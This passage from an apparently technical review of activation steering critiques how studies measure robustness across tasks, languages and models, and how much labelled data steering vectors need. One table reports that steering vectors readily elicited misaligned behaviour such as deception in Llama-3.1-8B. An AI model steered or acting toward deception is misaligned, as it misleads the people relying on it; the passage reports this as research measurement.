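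A weak method can do well on score retained. CAA passed the robustness gate on Gemma-7B with a refusal score of 0.58 on the original prompts and 0.48 in the worst case, or 83% of the original. These questions have two options, so a model that guessed would score about 0.50 and also pass. On Llama 2 7B Chat, CAA fell from 0.77 to 0.51 and failed. Both models ended up near chance, but the one that started lower passed. The control gate should catch such cases, and Gemma-7B did fail it, but the robustness result is misleading by itself.

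Base64 caused the largest and most consistent drops. For CAA and ITI, the steered scores on hallucination and refusal fell to between 0.46 and 0.51 on every model. Ding and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that steering is brittle, but a simpler explanation is that models of this size can't read Base64 well enough to answer the question, steered or not. Testing the unsteered model on easy questions in Base64 would show whether it can read the encoding.

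Changing the option labels is the fairest test because it does so without changing the question or the instructions. CAA's scores changed by at most 0.06 on either behaviour across the four models. This is reassuring because CAA's vectors come from activations at an answer letter, although the test still involves choosing between two labelled options.

### Another task

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested whether style vectors made from answers to general questions also work when a model writes summaries and emails. They made 36 vectors for traits such as a formal tone, rhyme and emojis. For each trait, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answered questions like "What makes a good cup of coffee?" under instructions to show the trait or avoid it. The researchers computed difference-of-means vectors from these answers,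 then chose the layer and steering strength that brought out the trait most while keeping the text coherent.

Some traits were hard to steer even on the original questions. The vectors for bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, formal tone and informal tone were among the ten most effective on both models. Those for rhyme, screenplay format and conditional sentences were among the ten least effective. A formal tone affects nearly every sentence, but rhyme depends on a few words at the ends of lines, so a vector applied with equal strength at every token seems poorly suited to producing rhyme.

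The new tasks came from PLUME, a benchmark of personal writing preferences. The models wrote 125 summaries of texts such as news articles and film reviews, and 100 emails based on other source texts. Many traits became weaker, especially in summaries. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that a strong style may be less natural in a summary, which is usually impersonal. Writing in the second person and using headers transferred poorly on both models, while the style of a tweet became much stronger.

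It is hard to say how much of this change came from the task, because the researchers also changed the scoring. GPT-4.1-mini rated the original answers from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o rated the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. The two judges may have different standards for what counts as a tweet. Using one judge and one scale for all the texts would remove this problem.

Trait scores also depend on how the model writes without steering. Chat models often use headers and address the reader as "you" when they give advice, so those traits may have scored well on the original questions with little contribution from steering. Summarizing a news article gives the model less reason to do either, so the trait score would fall even if the vector's effect stayed the same. Comparing gains over the unsteered model on both tasks would separate the vector's effect from the model's default style.

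The way the researchers tuned the vectors may also exaggerate the loss. They compared settings on just five randomly chosen questions, so some settings probably won by luck. We would expect the traits with those settings to score lower on any new test, even one with more questions of the original kind.

Applying a second steering vector at the same time weakened both traits. On the original questions, average trait scores dropped by 20 to 40 points out of 100 on Qwen and by 16 to 26 on Llama, depending on how the researchers combined the vectors. The combination methods that kept the traits strongest on Llama also made its text less coherent.

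With four vectors, most combinations showed little or none of the requested styles in the summaries and emails. This is partly because one of the methods scales every vector to length 1, averages them and multiplies the result by a fixed strength, so each of four vectors is applied at a quarter of the strength it would have alone. The text became more coherent as the researchers added vectors this way, which suggests that the fixed strength could have been higher. They make the same point, but note that an operator would then have to search for a new strength whenever the number of traits changed.

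### Another language

Yang and colleagues tested whether steering methods that learned from English examples still worked on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They used the combined score for target expression, relevance and fluency, and defined retention as

retention = average gain in the four other languages / gain in English

where each gain is relative to the unsteered model in the same language. If steering raises the combined score by 0.40 in English and by an average of 0.30 in the other languages, retention is 0.75. Because it compares gains, this measure avoids the main problem with Ding and colleagues' ratio. It becomes unstable when the English gain is tiny, since a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 would count as 200%, so the researchers left out methods with an English gain below 0.1.

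The next table shows some of the results for Gemma-2-2B. The middle columns give the English result and then the average for the other languages, on scales from 0 to 2. FLAS trains one network to move activations towards any concept the user describes.

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 1.00 |
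| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 | 0.92 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 → 1.09 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.04 → 0.10 | 0.79 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.45 | 0.57 |
| RePS | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.48 → 0.82 | 0.17 → 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 | 0.46 |
| FLAS | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.15 → 0.28 | 0.43 |

The difference-of-means vector added as much of the concept in the other languages as in English, but the losses in relevance and fluency more than doubled. If the test had measured only target expression, the vector's retention would have been about 98% instead of 46%. HyperSteer and RePS show the same pattern, but FLAS lost more than half of its concept gain.

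Prompting kept its full combined gain, but it made responses less relevant in the other languages than in English. A-PSR came close, perhaps because it learns to reproduce the effects of a prompt. Across both Gemma models, activation steering tended to retain less of its gain than prompting did, though methods differed widely.

The reason the side effects grow is unclear. For the difference-of-means method, the vector's link to English is probably not the whole explanation, because both groups of training examples were in English and the subtraction should remove most of what they share. A small model may also be less fluent in these languages and so tolerate less disturbance. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength for its results in English, so a weaker setting might have worked better in other languages. Trying a few strengths in each language would show whether the steering direction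 fails to transfer or only the strength does.

### Another model

An evaluator usually can't reuse one model's steering vector in another, because the two models' activations may have different numbers of dimensions and encode properties along different directions. Robustness across models therefore means that the same method still works when the evaluator computes a new vector for each model.

Tan and colleagues found that Llama and Qwen mostly agreed on which behaviours were easy to steer. The rank correlation between the two models was 0.77 with the original prompts and 0.59 with the changed ones. The researchers conclude that success depends mainly on the dataset. If so, a failure on one model could be a useful warning about another. But two models are limited evidence for such a general conclusion, and similar rankings don't guarantee effects of similar size.

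In Ding and colleagues' hallucination test, CAA raised the score by 0.14 on Gemma-7B but by only 0.06 on Qwen-2.5-7B. Subbiah and colleagues found that steering some traits worked well on one model and poorly on the other, with emojis easier to steer on Qwen and onomatopoeia easier on Llama. In truthfulness tests by Skifstad and colleagues and by Zhan and colleagues, ITI improved some models and made others worse.

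*Steering off Course* (2025) tests three methods on a much wider range of models, with up to 36 from 14 families. Many of the models did not improve, and some got worse. DoLa, the method aimed at factuality, compares the next-token predictions from a model's last layer with those from an earlier layer, and favours tokens that become more likely between the two. It leaves the activations alone, so it isn't activation steering. The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, do intervene on activations, but they make a model carry out a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. The results therefore don't show how often a sentiment or style vector would fail on a new model. They do show that testing on a handful of models can be misleading, since the original studies of all three methods had reported success on just a few.

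## Measuring data efficiency

Changing to another model means computing new steering vectors, and the effort depends on how many examples that takes. Papers often report one small number, such as two prompts or 40 samples, but it usually covers only part of the data.

### What counts as data

A steering method can use data for several purposes:

- computing the steering vector
- choosing the layer, the attention heads and the steering strength
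- training a component that many vectors share, such as a sparse autoencoder or a network that generates vectors

Papers tend to emphasize the number of examples used to compute the steering vector, but choosing where to steer can also take a lot of data. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) used up to 1,000 contrasting pairs per task to find the parts of the model worth steering or to compute vectors. For SVAMP, a set of school maths problems, it had 700 pairs and only 300 test questions.

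The number of examples can also overstate how much information they contain. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used 200 examples for each of 50 behaviours. They made each set by combining 20 questions with ten prompts, five that encouraged the behaviour and five that encouraged its opposite or something neutral. With only ten prompts behind them, these examples probably carry less information than 200 written independently. (The paper gives a total of 2,000 examples, but 50 sets of 200 make 10,000.)

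### ActAdd's single pair

Turner and colleagues write that ActAdd requires minimal labelled data, "just the steering prompt pair." The finished vector needs only that pair, but they tried various pairs to find ones that worked, and found most of the published ones within minutes. They also searched for settings, usually among strengths from 3 to 20 and layers from 6 to 24, and note that their statistics on this search are incomplete.

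Some attempts failed. On GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, a vector made by contrasting "Love" with a blank prompt didn't stop the model from continuing "I hate you because" with insults. A vector about weddings produced broken text at a strength of 100, although the same pair of prompts worked in another example.

Someone had to read the outputs to reject these attempts, and each reading is effectively a label. An operator who tries five pairs at 20 settings and reads three completions each time makes 300 judgements to get a vector computed from two prompts. Turner and colleagues say that good settings are stable in practice, so an operator may not need to repeat the whole search for every new vector.

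The film review test used "Love" and "Hate," a pair that had already worked on GPT-2-XL. To find out what a typical pair achieves, an evaluator could ask 20 people to write one pair each for the same property, then test the 20 resulting vectors at the same settings.

### ITI's few hundred examples

Li and colleagues report in their abstract that inference-time intervention (ITI) finds truthful directions with only a few hundred examples, and later in the paper that it uses as few as 40 samples. Both figures probably describe the same data, counted first as answers and then as questions. TruthfulQA has 817 questions with 5,918 labelled answers, so 5% of the questions is about 41 questions and 300 answers.

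The main results used far more. The table gives approximate numbers of answers, based on that average.

| Purpose | Questions | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Computing directions in the small-data experiments | 41 | 300 |
| Choosing the number of heads and the strength | 81 | 590 |
| Choosing heads and computing directions for the main results | 408 | 2,960 |

The doubling of Alpaca's score therefore came from roughly ten times as many answers as the abstract suggests.

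Other results better support the claim that steering needs little data. On LLaMA, ITI scored 43.5% on True×Info with 5% of the questions and 42.3% with half of them. The two tests followed different procedures, but the extra data clearly didn't bring a large improvement. When Li and colleagues varied the number of questions directly, truthfulness levelled off early. The direction in the head with the most accurate probe also stabilized quickly, though heads that separate true and false answers less cleanly may need more data.

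"Inference-Time Intervention: Eliciting Truthful Answers from a Language Model" also compares ITI with fine-tuning and few-shot prompting, which puts example questions and answers in the prompt. With 5% of the questions, fine-tuning reached a True×Info score of only 36.1%. Few-shot prompting beat both fine-tuning and ITI, so it made the best use of a small number of questions. However, its examples take up space in every prompt, which limits how many the model can use.

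The comparison may not be entirely fair. According to an appendix, the few-shot prompt contained 10% of the samples, not 5%. Fine-tuning also used additional unlabelled data, ordinary web text, to keep the model from drifting. Few-shot prompting doesn't always perform best. In Popp and colleagues' test of author style, prompting with three example abstracts did worse than prompting with none.

### How quickly a direction settles

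To measure data efficiency, an evaluator fixes a set of test prompts, computes steering vectors from training sets of different sizes, and scores each vector on those prompts. The evaluator should draw several random subsets of each size, because a single small subset might be unusually good or bad.

A simple model explains why the first few dozen examples often help the most. Suppose each contrasting pair gives the true direction plus random noise, and the noise is typically r times as long as the true difference. Averaging n independent pairs reduces the noise by a factor of √n. With thousands of dimensions, the noise is nearly at right angles to the true direction, so the cosine similarity between the computed vector and the true one is about

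1 / √(1 + r²/n)

| Pairs | Similarity when r = 3 | Similarity when r = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

When r is 3, pairs beyond the first 50 add little, but when r is 10, even 100 pairs give a poor estimate. The number of pairs that is enough for one property may therefore be far too small for another.

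Braun measured data efficiency for the multiple-choice behaviours in his thesis. For each behaviour, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew 25 random subsets at each smaller size and compared their vectors with the reference. Similarity generally rose with subset size, but the rate varied notably between datasets. He used 250 examples per vector by default.

His subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so the similarity has to reach 1 when a subset includes all of them, however noisy the reference is. In the simple model with r = 10, a vector from 250 pairs would have a similarity of about 0.93 to such a reference but only 0.85 to the true direction. Computing the reference from separate pairs would avoid the overlap.

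A vector's similarity to a reference also doesn't show what it does to the text, since very different vectors can have similar effects. How much data is enough varies between tests of the output. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) steered reasoning models that often failed to finish after pruning, which removes some of a model's weights. One model finished 34.2% of its answers to coding problems without steering and between 52.9% and 57.6% with it, whether the vector came from 50 examples per class, 100 or the full set. The comparison didn't include fewer than 50 examples per class, which might also have worked.

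*VSPO* (2026), which uses steering vectors during reinforcement learning, reports that gains levelled off later. Its score for how expert the responses sounded rose quickly over the first 100 to 150 pairs and more slowly after that. A larger model wrote the pairs, so they cost money but needed no human labels.

### Whether to retune the steering strength

An evaluator can keep one steering strength for all training sizes or choose a new one for each. Keeping it fixed isolates the effect of the data but may put small training sets at a disadvantage. Bas and Novak found that vectors from small sets worked best at low strengths, while those from larger sets could be applied more strongly before the text broke down. They conclude that ten examples can be enough to find the direction and that 100 or more allow stronger steering. They show detailed results for only one behaviour, speaking as a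 vegan, so it is unclear how well the pattern generalises.

The simple model above predicts the same pattern. A vector from n pairs is about √(1 + r²/n) times as long as the true difference, and the extra length is noise. With r = 3, ten pairs give a vector 1.38 times as long as the true one, compared with 1.04 times for 100 pairs. At the same strength, the vector from ten pairs disturbs the model more without pushing it further in the right direction. Bas and Novak did find that the difference between the two groups' activations shrank as they added examples.

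Retuning the steering strength for each dataset size lets small sets reach their best scores, but the examples used for tuning have to count as data. A vector built from ten examples, with its strength tuned on another 200, uses 210 examples. Reporting scores with both a fixed strength and a retuned one is most informative.

### SteerScope's two measures

Yang and colleagues fix the strength. Their benchmark, SteerScope, has 144 labelled examples for each concept, half with the concept and half without. They trained each method on 6, 12, 36 and 72 of these examples, or rows, and computed

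efficiency = 100 × gain with n rows / gain with all 144 rows

where each gain is the increase in the combined score over the unsteered model. If 12 rows give a gain of 0.30 and all 144 give 0.40, efficiency at 12 rows is 75%. Like the benchmark's measure of retention across languages, this one omits methods with a full-data gain below 0.1.

At each size they used the same 50 concepts and ten test prompts per concept, but only one random subset of the examples. Averaging over concepts makes this less of a problem. If the choice of subset typically changes a concept's gain by 0.12, and the choices are independent across concepts, it changes the average over 50 concepts by only about 0.02.

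A second measure, sample sensitivity, shows how much the choice of examples matters. Yang and colleagues trained each method on five random subsets of 24 rows and found the standard deviation of the five gains for each concept:

sensitivity = average over concepts of √(Σ(gᵢ − ḡ)² / 4)

Here gᵢ is the gain with subset i and ḡ is the average of the five gains. The random starting point of training stayed the same and the model always output its most probable token, so only the examples changed. For one concept with gains of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, the standard deviation is about 0.07.

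Low sensitivity can mean that a method does nothing. On the smaller Gemma, difference-of-means vectors had a sensitivity of 0.039 and an average gain of 0.027. A-PSR, which learns to reproduce the effects of a prompt, had a higher sensitivity of 0.119, but its average gain was 0.628, so it was far less sensitive relative to its gain. One sparse-autoencoder method had a sensitivity of 0.090 and a gain of only 0.009. It picks the dictionary entry that best separates the training examples, so it may pick a different entry when trained on a different subset.

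### Which methods need more examples

Yang and colleagues found that, on the larger Gemma, HyperSteer and difference-of-means vectors kept a relatively large share of their gains with only a few rows of data. A-PSR, FLAS, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more data to approach their full results.

For HyperSteer, "a few rows" means a few rows per concept. The researchers started from a pretrained version of its vector-generating network and trained it on many concepts together. At six rows each, 50 concepts supply 300 rows. Someone with six examples of one concept and no pretrained network couldn't expect the same result. Sharing a network across concepts doesn't guarantee data efficiency, since FLAS also shares one and needed more data.

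Two features of the set-up may make learned methods seem to need more data than they do. LoRA learns only from responses that contain the concept, so a balanced set of six rows gives it three examples. ReFT-r1 trains in batches of six rows for three epochs, so it receives 72 updates with all 144 rows but only three with the smallest set, if the researchers kept the same settings. Training for longer on the same six rows might have helped.

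The gains from the sensitivity test are a rough check on these findings. The next table compares them with the gains from all 144 rows, which come from the English part of the language test.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, 24 rows | Gemma-2-2B, 144 rows | Gemma-2-9B, 24 rows | Gemma-2-9B, 144 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt (no rows) | 0.785 | 0.844 | 1.062 | 1.028 |
| A-PSR | 0.628 | 0.947 | 0.914 | 1.180 |
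| LoReFT | 0.534 | 0.877 | 0.587 | 0.917 |
| HyperSteer | 0.251 | 0.584 | 0.714 | 0.913 |
| LoRA | 0.392 | 0.798 | 0.095 | 0.690 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.103 | 0.449 | 0.233 | 0.576 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 0.027 | 0.219 | 0.209 | 0.346 |
| FLAS | 0.053 | 0.615 | 0.171 | 0.854 |

The two tests used different methods to choose tokens and may have used different prompts, so small differences between their results mean little. Even the gains from the written prompt, which uses no training rows, differ by 0.03 to 0.06 between the tests.

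On the larger model with 24 rows, A-PSR kept about 77% of its gain, HyperSteer kept roughly the same share, and the difference-of-means vector kept about 60%. A-PSR's need for more data may therefore matter mainly below 24 rows. On the smaller model, the difference-of-means vector kept only about an eighth of its gain, so its reputation for efficiency doesn't hold for both models.

With 24 rows, A-PSR had the largest gain of any activation steering method on both models, but the written prompt did better without using any rows. A-PSR also learns from a written prompt, so not all of its information about the concept comes from the 24 rows. LoRA, which fine-tunes on the same rows, did much better than the difference-of-means vector on the smaller model and worse on the larger one. SteerScope doesn't include a prompt containing the training examples, so it can't show whether few-shot prompting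 would have produced a larger gain from them.

### Why percentages need the gains beside them

An invented comparison shows how a high efficiency score can mislead.

| Method | Gain with 12 rows | Gain with 144 rows | Efficiency at 12 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 100% |
| B | 0.45 | 0.90 | 50% |

Method A is twice as efficient as method B, but method B performs better with both 12 and 144 rows. A low efficiency score can be a good sign, because it may mean that a method keeps improving with more data. The percentage is useful for deciding whether to collect more examples, but the choice of method should depend on the gains.

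A paper should plot the gain from steering against the number of labelled examples, including those used for tuning, and show how much the gain varies between random subsets. The same graph should include prompting without examples, few-shot prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples. Side effects, such as lower relevance or fluency, need their own curves, because a small training set could produce the target attribute as strongly as a large one but with worse text.

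### Which kinds of behaviour steer well

More examples won't help much if a behaviour responds poorly to steering. Bas and Novak compared their 50 behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B, adding difference-of-means vectors at layer 15. The baseline was a short prompt telling the same model whom to imitate or how to behave. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly the responses showed each behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
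|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for the fifth category, style and formatting, varied widely. Steering worked well for double spacing, but for capital letters it often did worse than the prompt.

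Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's general disposition but doesn't easily supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. This is plausible, since naming Marie Curie in a prompt makes it easy for the model to recall facts about her. Asking the steered model questions about her life would test the explanation more directly. The size of the activation difference between the two groups of training examples didn't predict which behaviours could be steered well (correlation −0.045).

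The ranking in the table is less certain than it looks. When the researchers varied the steering strength, personas and style reached the highest scores, and personality traits peaked lower. Only the poor result for public figures appears in both the table and this test. The paper gives no scores for the unsteered model, which might already seem agreeable or conscientious, and no results for fine-tuning, although it lists fine-tuning among the approaches compared.

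Across all behaviours, steered responses averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while Llama and GPT-4 with prompts averaged about 80 and 88. The steering averages cover all trials, so they may include strengths far above the useful range and overstate the damage at a well-chosen strength. But steering's personality scores are only three points above prompting's, and the paper doesn't show how relevant or coherent those responses were.
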